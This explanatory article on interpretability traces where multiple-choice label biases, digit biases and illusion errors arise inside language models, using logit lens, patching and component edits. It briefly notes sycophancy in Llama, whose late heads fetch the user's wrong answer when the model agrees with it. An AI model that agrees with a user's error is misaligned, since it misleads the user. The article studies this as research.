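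In Olmo, patches before layer 24 left the answer to the Colors questions at A. A patch at layer 24 changed it to B, and no later layer undid the change. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, where patches at layers 22 and 23 had small effects. As in the six-layer network, the early patches fail because later heads can still read the A version's list of options. After a patch at layer 23, the heads in layer 24 read that list and bring back the original answer.

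The researchers patched attention and MLP outputs separately and found that the effect at layer 24 came from a single attention head. At least one head has to move information about the options to the last position, but the effect could have been spread across many heads and layers.

Under the lens, the correct letter made its largest gains at layers 26 and 29, two and five layers after the decisive one. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses a common variant of this readout, ranking the four answer letters under the lens at every layer. In Olmo, such a ranking would show when the letter becomes ready for output, which happens after the model selects the option. Wiegreffe and colleagues themselves warn that a null result from the lens in an early layer is uninformative.

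### What happens after layer 24

Wiegreffe and colleagues hypothesize that information in the stream takes a couple of layers to turn into higher scores for the answer tokens. If so, layer 24 has already written the answer, and the later layers only need to convert it into those scores.

Another of their experiments suggests that the later layers do more than that. They patched from a prompt with the labels A/B/C/D into one with the labels 1/2/3/4, keeping the correct option in the same position. If layer 24 had written the label, a patch there should have made Olmo answer "A" instead of "1", but this time the decisive layer was 29. The researchers suggest that Olmo encodes the position of the correct option, such as "first", at layer 24 and the label at that position, such as "A", only at layer 29.

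The contributions of individual components fit this explanation. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 increased the correct letter's lead over the other three. The MLPs have about twice as many parameters, but they mostly raised all four letters together. Only attention can fetch an unfamiliar label from the prompt, although an MLP could learn a fixed translation from "first" to "A". In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads contribute noticeably to any answer letter, and some of them favour particular letters.

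None of this shows that the head in layer 24 directs the later ones. Lieberum and colleagues had already found an earlier head that directs later ones in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 80 layers. They identified *correct letter heads*, which attend from the last position to the correct letter and copy it into the output, much like the answer retrieval heads in Llama. Patching one earlier head, which attends to the text of the correct option, had a large effect on the answer, although that head's own output did little to raise the correct letter's score. When they changed only its contribution to the queries of the correct letter heads, those heads shifted their attention to a different letter.

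The same experiment on Olmo would test whether the head in layer 24 affects the answer by directing the heads in layers 26, 27 and 29. A researcher could test whether those heads look up the label or translate a position into a letter by preventing the last position from attending to the labels after layer 24. If the model still gave the right letter, a fixed translation would be enough.

A *tuned lens*, which adds a trained correction at each layer, would also help. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in a 12-layer model, the tuned lens predicted the next token correctly 24.6% of the time at layer 7. The plain lens was correct 17.0% of the time at layer 7 and 22.7% at layer 8, so the correction made similar accuracy possible about one layer earlier. If a tuned lens could read Olmo's answer at layer 24, the information there would need only a simple transformation to be ready for output.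 The researcher would have to shuffle the labels while training the lens. Otherwise it could learn that the first option is always A and output a letter when the stream contained only a position.

The delay also differs between models. Chen and colleagues swapped the labels of two options in Llama and ran a similar comparison, and the lens and patching both gave about layer 17. So we can't correct a lens reading by subtracting a standard number of layers.

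### Before the last position

Lieberum and colleagues note that this kind of patching finds a cross-section of the computation, a set of components that separates what comes before from what comes after. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only the last position, so their result shows when the selection reaches that position, but the model may have made the selection earlier at another token.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for an earlier selection in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes at the line break after the last option, before the prompt asks for an answer. In the middle layers, the probes could already identify the winning option. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, the same probes still identified the winner's position but no longer its letter. Close to the answer, the letter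 was decodable and the position was not. These results, from two other models and a different method, support the order that Wiegreffe and colleagues inferred for Olmo. Wong and colleagues also cite a similar result from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace computations inside networks. In that result, information about the option's place in the list moves to the last token position in the middle layers.

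The winner may be decodable at that line break without the model using it there. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the stream that lies along the directions their probes had learned. Doing this at the line break hardly changed the answer, but doing it at the opening bracket just before the answer had a large effect. The line break might still influence the answer through other directions.

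They found a stronger effect at the line breaks after individual options, where another probe could decode whether the preceding option was correct. They altered only this correctness signal, to mark a different letter's option as correct. In Llama, this moved that letter's score 75% to 87% of the way to its value in a run where that option really was correct. In Qwen, it moved the score 38% to 45% of the way. The models therefore seem to use judgements they make while reading the options, even though the combined judgement after the last option had little effect.

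Kamath and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. Components representing "correct answer" were active at the tokens for 1945 and attracted attention from heads at the last position. Weakening these components at 1945 and strengthening them at another option changed the letter the model gave.

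This can't be how models answer every multiple-choice question. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that if the options come before the question, the model cannot know which one is correct while reading them. Yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 91.8% of easy school science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. In three Llama models, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the correct letter in both orders.

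The post's author concludes that correctness signals at the options are not the main mechanism. But the analysis ranks heads by their direct contribution to the output, so it mainly finds the heads that write the letter. The author concedes that a mechanism based on correctness signals might use those same heads or work indirectly. Two different ways of selecting an option could therefore use the same late heads, and a list of those heads would not show which one the model used.

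### Letters that lead midway and then lose

Besides showing the answer too late, the lens can show a preference in the middle of the network that never reaches the output. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, none of which was a label in the prompt. Olmo then switched abruptly to the correct label at layer 29, and Qwen did so at layer 23 of 28. The same happened with the labels O, E, B and P.

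Patching gave the same timing in Olmo. The stream from a Q/Z/R/X prompt decisively promoted the new letter only from layer 29 on, compared with layer 24 when the correct option moved within a list labelled A to D. The delay seems to come from the unfamiliar letters, since A to D stayed negligible when the labels were 1/2/3/4.

A researcher who stopped at the middle layers would report a preference for the wrong set of letters. But these runs all ended in correct answers, so later layers had replaced the familiar letters. The middle layers may favour the familiar letters because the model represents "the first option" in a form that already favours A, since lists so often begin with A. Lieberum and colleagues found some evidence for this. The queries and keys of their correct letter heads partly encoded an item's place in a list, but this explained the heads' behaviour much less well when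 random letters replaced A to D.

Qwen showed another temporary preference even with the usual labels. At layer 20, the lens showed a fairly strong lean towards A, which Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest may reflect how common that token is. From layer 22 on, the model treated the four letters much alike. The lean at layer 20 looks just like a bias, but we would have to test whether it changes the answers on balanced questions to know if it is one.

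### From correct answers to biased ones

Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so their sample can't settle that question about Qwen. If the lean towards A had survived to the output on a question whose answer was C, the model would have got it wrong, and they would have excluded the question. The experiments in *MIB* that trace individual variables use the same filter. It suits studies of how a model succeeds, but it removes many of the cases in which a bias decides the answer.

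The conclusion about the lens still applies to biased answers. A wrong answer, like a right one, can be present in the stream before it is output-ready, so a bias that first appears under the lens at layer 26 may have begun earlier. The late heads probably also play the same role, since Llama's answer retrieval heads fetch the user's wrong answer when the model agrees with it. But we can't conclude that a bias begins at layer 24, because the model could become biased toward an option while it is still reading the list, and the head in layer 24 would only pass on the result.

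A bias toward "A" could be a preference for the first position or for the letter itself, because "A" usually labels the first option. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) separated these preferences using legal questions with the question text removed, and found that the bias on its items depended mainly on position and secondarily on the label. If Olmo preferred the first position, we would expect that preference to affect the selection by layer 24. A preference for the letter A could enter later, when the model retrieves the label. Chinchilla has heads that could produce such a preference, since they attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is correct. Patching a biased model with the position and the label changed separately would test this.

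A bias also matters more when the model scores the correct letter only slightly above the others. Wiegreffe and colleagues tracked Olmo's base model through training and found that it learned symbol binding between 80,000 and 100,000 steps. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps it usually ranked the correct letter first, but by small margins, which grew with further training. If a fixed preference adds 0.5 to A's score, it overturns a lead over A of 0.3 but not a lead of 5. On the harder datasets, the margins were still small at the end of training, so a preference of the same size could change more answers there. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that small margins may also explain why small edits to a model's parameters can reduce a label bias such as GPT-2's lean towards A.

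## GPT-2's preference for answer A: what editing a component shows

GPT-2, a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019, answers "A" to most multiple-choice questions, even when A is wrong. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, traced this preference to individual vectors in the MLPs of late layers. In some of the models, rewriting one such vector raised accuracy from zero to 100%. The bias may still originate elsewhere. Their method finds the components that write the answer, regardless of what activates them, and an edit can correct the bias even at a place that contributed nothing to it.

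### How often GPT-2 answers A

Li and Gao used five sets of questions and kept only the questions whose correct answer was not A, so every "A" is a mistake. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model answered A.

| Questions (number of options) | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which person received something (2) | 45.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Order of three objects (3) | 63.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
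| Possible end year of an event (4) | 32.1 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| ARC, school science (4) | 54.6 | 91.6 | 97.6 | 69.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 34.8 | 81.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

These sets are not balanced, but they still give a lower limit on the bias. In a balanced four-option set, A is wrong on three-quarters of the questions. If Medium answers A on 91.6% of those, it answers A on at least 68.7% of the whole set, even if it never answers A when A is right. An unbiased model would answer A on 25%.

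The preference barely depends on what the question is about. When Li and Gao replaced the question and the options with random words, GPT-2 Large still answered A 95% of the time and GPT-2 XL did so every time.

### Scoring each component

Li and Gao located the bias with a form of direct logit attribution, which relies on the residual stream being a sum. Write w_A and w_B for the directions that the output matrix uses to score A and B, and leave normalisation aside. The final logit difference is then

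A − B = (w_A − w_B) · h_0 + Σ (w_A − w_B) · c,

where h_0 is the starting vector at the last position and the sum runs over the output c of every head and every MLP. Each component gets a score, and the scores add up to the model's actual preference.

An MLP's output splits further, into thousands of terms:

MLP(x) = Σ k_n(x) v_n.

Each v_n is a *value vector*, a fixed direction stored in the weights (not to be confused with the values in an attention head). The coefficient k_n(x) is a number that the MLP computes from its input x. One value vector therefore contributes

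k_n(x) × (w_A − w_B) · v_n

to the logit difference. If the coefficient is 6 and the stored direction favours A by 0.5 per unit, the contribution is 3.

Li and Gao first scored whole MLPs. The MLPs that favoured A most were in layer 9 of 12 (counting from 0) in GPT-2 Small, layer 20 of 24 in Medium, layer 34 of 36 in Large, and layers 37, 38 and 44 of 48 in XL. The last one or two MLPs in each model favoured the correct letter, but not by enough to reverse the answer.

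Within these layers, they took the ten value vectors with the largest products of coefficient and length, and kept those that scored A more than 4 above the correct letter. They then multiplied each vector by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. In GPT-2 Large, the top tokens for vector 1541 of layer 34 include "A", "An" and "Aires". In GPT-2 Medium, vector 3713 of layer 20 promotes "a", "an", "another" and "something". One of the vectors in GPT-2 Small promotes "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It".

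Li and Gao conclude that the models stored the bias in these vectors during pretraining, but the vectors in Medium and Small look more like general-purpose vectors for articles and sentence openings. The answer "A" after "Answer:" can be the same token as the article at the start of a sentence, so a vector that helps predict ordinary text might raise the score of A as a side effect.

The scores also depend on how the components are normalised. Li and Gao's formula normalises each component separately, so their scores don't add up to the model's logit difference, as they would if every component's output were divided by the scale of the complete final stream. Normalising a value vector separately also cancels the size of its coefficient, so the vector gets almost the same score whether its coefficient is 0.1 or 10. The size of the coefficient matters only earlier, when they choose the ten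 vectors.

### What makes the vector active

The coefficient comes from the MLP's input, which earlier layers produce. An attribution score combines the stored direction and the coefficient into one number and assigns all of it to the vector.

Suppose a value vector in layer 20 adds 0.5 to the logit difference between A and the correct answer, B, for each unit of its coefficient. A head in layer 18 attends to the list of options and writes 6 units along a direction that has no direct effect on the logits. The MLP in layer 20 reads that direction, which sets the vector's coefficient to 6. Without the head, the coefficient would be 0. The rest of the network lowers the difference by 1. The final logit difference is 6 × 0.5 − 1 = 2, so the model answers A.

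As in the six-layer network, attribution gives a nonzero score only to the component that writes the answer, so the value vector scores 3 and the head scores 0. The example also includes a bystander vector in layer 22. Its coefficient is 6 as well, but its stored direction favours neither letter, so it scores 0. The table shows the results of three interventions.

| Intervention | From the layer 20 vector | From the bystander | Final A minus B | Answer |
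|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Set the layer 18 head to zero | 0 | 0 | −1 | B |
| Set the layer 20 vector to zero | 0 | 0 | −1 | B |
| Rewrite the bystander to favour B by 0.5 per unit | 3 | −3 | −1 | B |

All three interventions correct the answer. The first works because the head activates the layer 20 vector. The last acts on a vector that did not contribute to the bias.

GPT-2's behaviour suggests that something upstream matters. With one solved example added to the prompt, GPT-2 Large averaged 38.5% correct across the five sets. Without an example it cannot have averaged more than about 0.7%, because it answered A on nearly every question. The weights were the same, so the example must have changed some coefficients, some attention patterns, or both. This also limits what the random-word test can show, because its prompts keep the words "Question", "Answer Choices"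 and "Answer", and a list that begins with A, any of which could be activating the vectors.

Li and Gao also found a possible upstream component, head 12 of layer 18 in Medium, which is two layers before the MLP they identified and attends strongly to the "A" in the list. When they swapped its attention between "A" and the correct letter, Medium answered about 92% of the two-option questions correctly. The same swap corrected 24% of the ARC questions and under 2% of the CommonsenseQA questions, and swaps in the other three models mostly had no effect. Li and Gao take this to mean that MLPs matter more than heads.

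The result for Medium could also mean that the head helps to activate the MLP on the two-option questions. The result doesn't prove this, because the head also writes letters directly into the stream, and the swap makes it write the correct one. Repeating the swap while holding the layer 20 coefficients at their old values would separate the two effects. If the answer stayed at A, the head would have been acting through the MLP.

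### What the edit changed

To correct the bias, Li and Gao replaced a value vector v with

v − λ₁ w_A + λ₂ w_correct,

where w_correct is the output direction of a correct letter, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 8. They tested the edited models on questions that the originals had answered with A, so accuracy started at zero. After an edit to vector 1853 of layer 9, Small scored 100% on all five sets. Editing vector 1541 of layer 34 brought Large to between 96.7% and 100%. Medium improved less evenly, from 26.9% on CommonsenseQA to 99.4% on the two-option questions.

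The edit does far more than remove a preference for A. It subtracts the direction for A once and adds the direction for a correct letter eight times. Li and Gao also tried smaller values of λ₂, and the accuracy of Small on ARC fell quickly:

| λ₂ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 93.0 | 63.9 | 16.8 | 1.3 |

Every column subtracts the same amount of the A direction. At λ₂ = 2 the edit still adds some of the correct letter but corrects almost nothing, so nearly all of the improvement at λ₂ = 8 comes from what the edit adds. None of the tests subtracts the A direction alone, which would directly test whether the vector causes the bias. The edit works better in GPT-2 Large at λ₂ = 2, with 37.5% on ARC and 99.9% on the two-option questions, so the vector there may well contribute more of the bias than the one in GPT-2 Small does.

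The interpretation also depends on which letter the edit adds, and Li and Gao do not state whether it is the correct answer to each question. If the edit raised the same letters every time, GPT-2 Small could reach 100% only if it already ranked the correct letter above all the others except A on every question. That would be very surprising for a model of 124 million parameters on five-option commonsense questions. The results make more sense if the edit supplied the answer to each question, but then the accuracy reflects the strength of the edit rather than how well the model chooses without the bias.

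Vector 788, in the same layer, decodes to "and", "in", "to" and "or". Li and Gao's method flagged it as biased only half as often as vector 1853, but it was the better one to edit. Editing it also brought Small to 100% on every set, and at λ₂ = 3 it gave 70.6% on ARC, compared with 16.8% for vector 1853.

The reason is probably just that vector 788 has the larger coefficient on these prompts. The edit's effect on the logits is the change in the stored direction multiplied by the coefficient, so editing a vector with a large coefficient can have a large effect whatever the vector wrote before, as with the bystander in the example.

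Li and Gao checked for side effects by giving the edited models the original versions of two tasks, completing a plain sentence with a name or a year. Average accuracy was 79% to 91% for names and 96% to 99% for years. The damage was modest, but this test gives little evidence about where the bias was, because the correct completions were names and digits. Extra score for a letter such as "C" would change the answer only if the letter then outscored the correct completion.

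### Whether a successful edit proves the location

Taking the success of the edits as evidence that their location was right assumes that editing a wrong location would have failed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Earlier researchers had located facts with *causal tracing*. They added noise to the words naming the subject of a fact, restored the clean activations at one layer, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. The layers where this recovered the most probability were thought to hold the fact, and so to be the best ones to edit.

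Hase and colleagues edited facts at many layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer. The tracing results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit, and editing often worked well at layers where tracing had not located the fact. In one variant of the task, tracing predicted success somewhat, but the layer number predicted it far better.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations, so that they would not reject a good location because of a poorly chosen edit. In their test case, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. A successful edit at the suspected location is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is computed there if an edit almost anywhere else would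 also have succeeded.

Later work also partly supports localisation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared edits to the components that look up a fact with edits elsewhere. Edits to the lookup components carried over better to new question formats and made it harder to retrain the model to give the old answer. So an edit's location can considerably affect how well it generalises, even when many locations work equally well on the original test.

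A better experiment on GPT-2 would be to remove only the answer-A component of the suspected vector, do the same to equally active vectors nearby, and compare the results on prompts with other formats and labels. If editing the suspected vector reduced the bias clearly more than editing the others, that vector would be a cause of the bias, although something upstream might still be activating it.

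### When other components make up the loss

Removing a component that contributes to a bias can also fail to remove the bias, because later layers can compensate. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023), a later attention layer often made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the leading token.

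GPT-2's last MLPs, which favour the correct letter over A, may also be reacting to A's lead. Suppose the vector in layer 20 adds 3 to A's lead, and the last MLP subtracts 1 because A is ahead. If removing the vector also removes that opposition, A's lead falls by only 2. Both figures are correct, because attribution measures the vector's direct effect (3) and ablation measures its net effect after the MLP responds (2).

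In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested how general this compensation is by ablating single heads in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. Compensation occurred throughout, and part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales everything else when one component is missing. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original effect, so a researcher can't correct an ablation result by adding a fixed allowance for it.

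### The letter or the first position

The vectors Li and Gao found suggest that GPT-2 may prefer both the letter A and the first position. Some decode to "A" or "a", and one in layer 20 of GPT-2 Medium decodes to "first", "First" and "1". Their experiments do not separate the two preferences.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the two preferences in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, which covers 20 language models. Removing the letters from the options while keeping the order reduced the bias considerably. They concluded that the bias came mainly from *token bias*, a preference for particular letters as tokens. *Position bias*, a preference for particular places in the list, was also present but less regular. In the previous section's legal-question experiment, position accounted for more of the bias, so the balance seems to depend on the model and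 the task.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, found separate components in Llama-2 7B for a bias towards particular answer words and a bias towards the first option. To look for the word bias without using a prompt, they took the MLP value vectors that strongly promote one of the possible answer words and added up the logits these vectors give to each word. On a task of classifying film reviews, "positive" got a higher total than "negative", and the model also answered "positive" more often. The gap was larger for "good" and "bad" and reversed for "satisfied" and "disappointed", and the model's answers changed in the same way both times. On ARC questions, the same model leaned towards "A". They also found a head that favoured the first option even when they changed the order of the options.

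The totals leave out the coefficients, so a vector that is almost never active counts as much as one that is active on every prompt. The agreement with the model's answers is encouraging, but it is based on only a few word pairs.

When choosing which vectors to remove, though, Zhou and colleagues do measure the coefficients on a sample of prompts. They require each to have a low *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Coefficients of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 would probably pass, but 1, 6 and 11 would not. A vector that passes adds nearly the same amount to the same answer whatever the question, so it is much closer to a built-in bias than a vector that only has a high attribution score.

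However, all the prompts in the sample belong to the same task. In the numerical example, the head in layer 18 responds to the list of options, so the coefficient would be 6 on every multiple-choice prompt and the vector would pass. Low variation shows that a contribution doesn't depend on the particular question, but it may still depend on the format. A researcher would have to vary the format to find out.

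Changing the labels alters what models answer. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) replaced A to D with Roman numerals and other labels, and changed nothing else. Accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points on average between the best and worst labels. The largest drop was in Mistral-7B, from 80.4% to 54.5% on a reading-comprehension test. To find the components responsible, they used path patching, replacing one attention head's output at a time while holding the others fixed. In Llama-2 7B, a few heads had noticeable effects, nearly all of them in layers 15 to 25 of 32, and the two strongest attended almost entirely to the labels.

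Setting the strongest heads to zero slightly improved accuracy, which suggests that the model can answer without them. But holding the other heads fixed blocks any effect a head has through later heads, so a head that influenced the answer only in that way would have looked unimportant.

### Removing position from a reward model

A study of reward models shows how much the results of the same intervention can vary. A *reward model* scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores in training. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions, placing the correct option at each position from A to D in turn. They calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, which is zero for a model that ignores position.

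To remove the bias, they averaged the final-layer activations for responses that chose the option at a given position, and subtracted the average for responses that chose options elsewhere. This gave a direction p for each position. After making the directions perpendicular to one another, they subtracted each one from the activation h, just before the model turns h into a score:

h_new = h − Σ (p · h) p.

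They also tested how decodable position was at this point, using the AUC. This is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the AUC for the most recognisable position and the spread in accuracy on school mathematics questions.

| Reward model | AUC for position | Spread before (points) | Spread after (points) |
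|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.653 | 27.7 | 4.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.889 | 17.2 | 16.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.935 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.642 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

Removing the directions eliminated most of the bias in DeBERTa, which strongly favoured the last option. It eliminated hardly any in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, although position was much easier to decode there. So how well a probe decodes position at the final layer does not predict how much of the bias depends on those directions.

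When Fein and colleagues removed a single trained direction from the activations of Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC for position fell from 0.889 to 0.511, which is almost chance. They used a different procedure to find that direction, so the result doesn't show that their main intervention erased position as thoroughly. But it makes a simple position signal that they missed a less likely explanation for the remaining bias.

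The position of an option might instead affect how well the model evaluates it. If earlier layers compare the third option with the question less accurately than the first, the model will judge the third option's quality less accurately, and the final activation need not encode its position. Subtracting a position direction at the end can't repair that judgement. DeBERTa may have been easier to correct because it had little ability to judge quality. It preferred a correct mathematics solution to an incorrect one only about half the time.

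### Correcting the final scores

A researcher who only wants balanced answers can intervene even later, at the final logits. Zheng and colleagues did roughly this. They shuffled the options on a small sample of questions to estimate how much probability a model gives each letter regardless of the option's content, then divided that preference out of the model's predictions on other questions. They did not need to know which heads or MLPs produced the preference.

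The same approach would work for a stereotype. Suppose that after a sentence about a surgeon, a model gives "he" a logit 1.5 higher than "she", although the text doesn't indicate the surgeon's gender. Subtracting 1.5 from the logit for "he" makes the two words equally likely, whether the preference came from an MLP in the last layer or from an association that the first layers attached to the word "surgeon".

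Correcting the logits works because every path through the network ends there, so its success doesn't show where the preference began. A fixed correction also can't adjust to a bias that changes with the input. A sentence about a nurse might need a correction in the opposite direction. Similarly, Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections for "No" usually lost much of their benefit when the prompt format changed.

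## Digits, a visual illusion and chess moves: the case for a late origin

A bias may sometimes originate in the layer where it first shows. In the second version of the six-layer network, the MLP in layer 5 adds 2.4 to A's lead on every prompt, and the layers before it contribute nothing. There are reasons to expect something similar in trained networks.

During training, a language model learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token. When the text so far doesn't settle what comes next, the best guess depends on how often each token occurs in general. Researchers call this learned default a *prior*. A prior is most useful once the network has extracted what it can from the prompt, so the last layers are a natural place to add it.

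Suppose 30.1% of the numbers in the training text begin with 1 and 4.6% begin with 9. A network with no other information should give "1" a logit about ln(30.1/4.6) = 1.9 higher than "9". If late layers added a prior of this size, it would mostly change answers the network is unsure of, as a fixed preference for the letter A would. Late layers might also replace a correct answer that earlier layers have already formed.

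Sycophancy in Llama instead fits the rival account, in which an earlier layer writes a signal that is not yet ready for output and the late layers act on it. Lens results can look the same under both accounts.

### A preference for small digits

The percentages above come from Benford's law, which describes the first digits of numbers in many real-world collections. The share of numbers that begin with digit d is

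P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digits in 22.4 terabytes of training text closely follow Benford's law. They then tested six open models on seven kinds of arithmetic and algebra questions, chosen so that the digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers. The models overused small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. The skew was much stronger in the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer, as we would expect if a prior matters most when the model is unsure.

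Shao and colleagues applied the logit lens to questions on which the model was uncertain, to find the layer responsible. When the model wrote 1, that digit had little advantage in the middle layers and pulled ahead only in the last few. Larger digits emerged earlier and more gradually.

The preference appears so late partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. One criterion was that the entropy of the digit probabilities, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, had to exceed 3.0 bits at layer 26. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and at 3.0 bits no digit can have more than about 35% of the probability. Any strong preference on these questions must therefore appear after layer 26. The contrast between small and large digits is better evidence, because the researchers compared them at similar levels of uncertainty.

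They also examined the MLP neurons, each of which consists of a value vector and its coefficient. To score how much a vector favours a digit, they ranked all tokens by the logits the vector gives them, then divided the sum of the ten digits' ranks by that digit's rank. If 1 ranks 10th and the other nine digits rank about 1,000th, 1 scores 9,010/10 = 901 and the others score about 9 each. The scores of the ten digits, combined over all neurons, correlated with the digits' frequencies in the training text at r = 0.949.

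This suggests that the MLP weights reflect how common each digit is, although Shao and colleagues note that only controlled changes to the training data could prove that the text caused the bias. As with GPT-2's late MLP vectors, the stored directions also do not show what activates the neurons.

Finally, they zeroed the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1, but only while the model was writing digits, and restricted its output to digits at those points. The table gives the results for linear equations. The last column is the percentage corrected minus the change in accuracy.

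| Model | Digit 1 before (%) | Digit 1 after (%) | Wrong answers corrected (% of all questions) | Right answers lost (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 16.21 | 12.98 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.49 | 10.87 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.85 | 14.13 | 5.05 | 4.37 |
| Gemma2-9B | 11.04 | 10.98 | 2.14 | 1.85 |

These neurons help produce the digit 1. On a task that asks for the nearest whole-number root, zeroing them lowered the share of 1 in Mistral from 21.64% to 10.70%. Zeroing also corrected some wrong answers, but this is weaker evidence that the bias had caused those errors, because in three of the four models nearly as many right answers became wrong. In Gemma, about 4% of the answers switched between right and wrong even though the share of 1 barely changed. Those switches probably reflect a general disturbance more than the removal of a preference for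 1. Zeroing equally active neurons that do not favour 1 would show the size of that disturbance.

The rival account is that earlier layers write a signal when the model is unsure, and the late neurons respond to it. To test this, a researcher could record the neurons' coefficients on easy and hard questions. If the coefficients barely change, that would suggest the late layers store a default. If they rise with uncertainty, the researcher could patch the residual stream before those layers to find out what raises them.

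### Questions with nothing to answer

If a bias is a fixed prior, it should remain when a question contains nothing to answer. A *content-free input* tests this by keeping a question's format but removing its information, as in "What is N/A plus N/A?" Li and Gao's random-word questions for GPT-2 were one version. If the digit bias is a default that matches the training text, a model that answers such a question with a number should start that number with 1 about 30% of the time. If the preference disappears, it depends on something in real questions, and the layers that process their content become more likely sources.

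A bias that remains on content-free input could still enter early, because an early layer can add a constant bias. *For What Reason?* measured how much each layer of its LLaMA model directly pushes the answer towards "able" or "unable". Layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable" whichever answer was right. A researcher could look for the source by zeroing one component at a time on the content-free input and checking which change removes the bias.

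### A correct dot that may be only a digit

In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer seems to form and then give way to a wrong one. The picture has a short slanted line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. The line points to the top dot, but only 6 of 131 people chose it, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five models that accept both images and text erred in the same direction, choosing the top dot in 2 of 299 trials.

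Watanabe and colleagues examined one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, in detail. Probes on its *vision encoder*, which processes the image before passing it to the language model, recovered the line's angle to within about 2.2 degrees. They also recovered the dot the line points to with an average error of 0.6 dots, while the model's own answers were off by more than four. The encoder therefore supplies the necessary information, but the language model may never use it to work out where the line leads.

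The researchers then supplied the first words of the model's reply and used the lens to read the next digit at each of the 64 layers.

| Supplied words | Leading digit in the middle layers | Final probability of "1" | Final probability of "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | 1 | 0.039 | 0.292 |
| "The line would hit dot number" | 1 | 0.090 | 0.190 |
| "The topmost dot is the" | 1 | 0.944 | 0.007 |
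| "The number five is the" | 5 | 0.029 | 0.858 |

In the first three cases, the probability of "1" rose steeply at layers 35 to 45 and peaked at about 0.40 to 0.50. "1" persisted when the wording only required the model to recall that the topmost dot is the first, but digits around 5 replaced it at about layers 45 to 63 when the wording required a visual judgement. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the late layers override a correct answer with a human-like mistake.

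The lens results come from 10 trials for each set of supplied words. If all ten used the same picture and prompt, the readings would be nearly identical, because the model computes these probabilities before any sampling. The researchers never patched or ablated an activation. They tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. Changes such as naming the illusion or asking the model to ignore prior knowledge hardly affected the average answer, which stayed above 5. Telling the model the correct answer lowered the average to 1.35.

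A more basic problem is that the correct answer in this picture is always "1". Qwen2.5 models write numbers one digit at a time, so "1" is also the first token of 10 and 11. A model that assigned equal probability to the 11 dots would give "1" a probability of 3/11, or 27%, and every other digit 9%. "1" would lead in the middle layers even if the model had no information about where the line pointed. The measured peak is higher than 27%, but a general preference for small digits could have raised it.

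The recall prompt does not rule this out, since the topmost dot is the first one wherever the line points. Watanabe and colleagues recommend using pictures in which the correct dot is in the middle of the column. If the line pointed to the eighth dot and the lens showed "8" midway through the network, the model would probably have found the right dot. If the lens still showed "1", there may have been no correct answer to override. Deleting the line would make the picture a content-free input, and a model that still answered "5" would have a default for dots near the middle of the column.

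Even if "1" is a genuine answer, something must determine whether the late layers replace it. The recall prompt and the first judgement prompt both end in "the", so attention heads must carry the information that distinguishes them to the last position. If they do this before layer 45, the replacement begins before the lens shows it.

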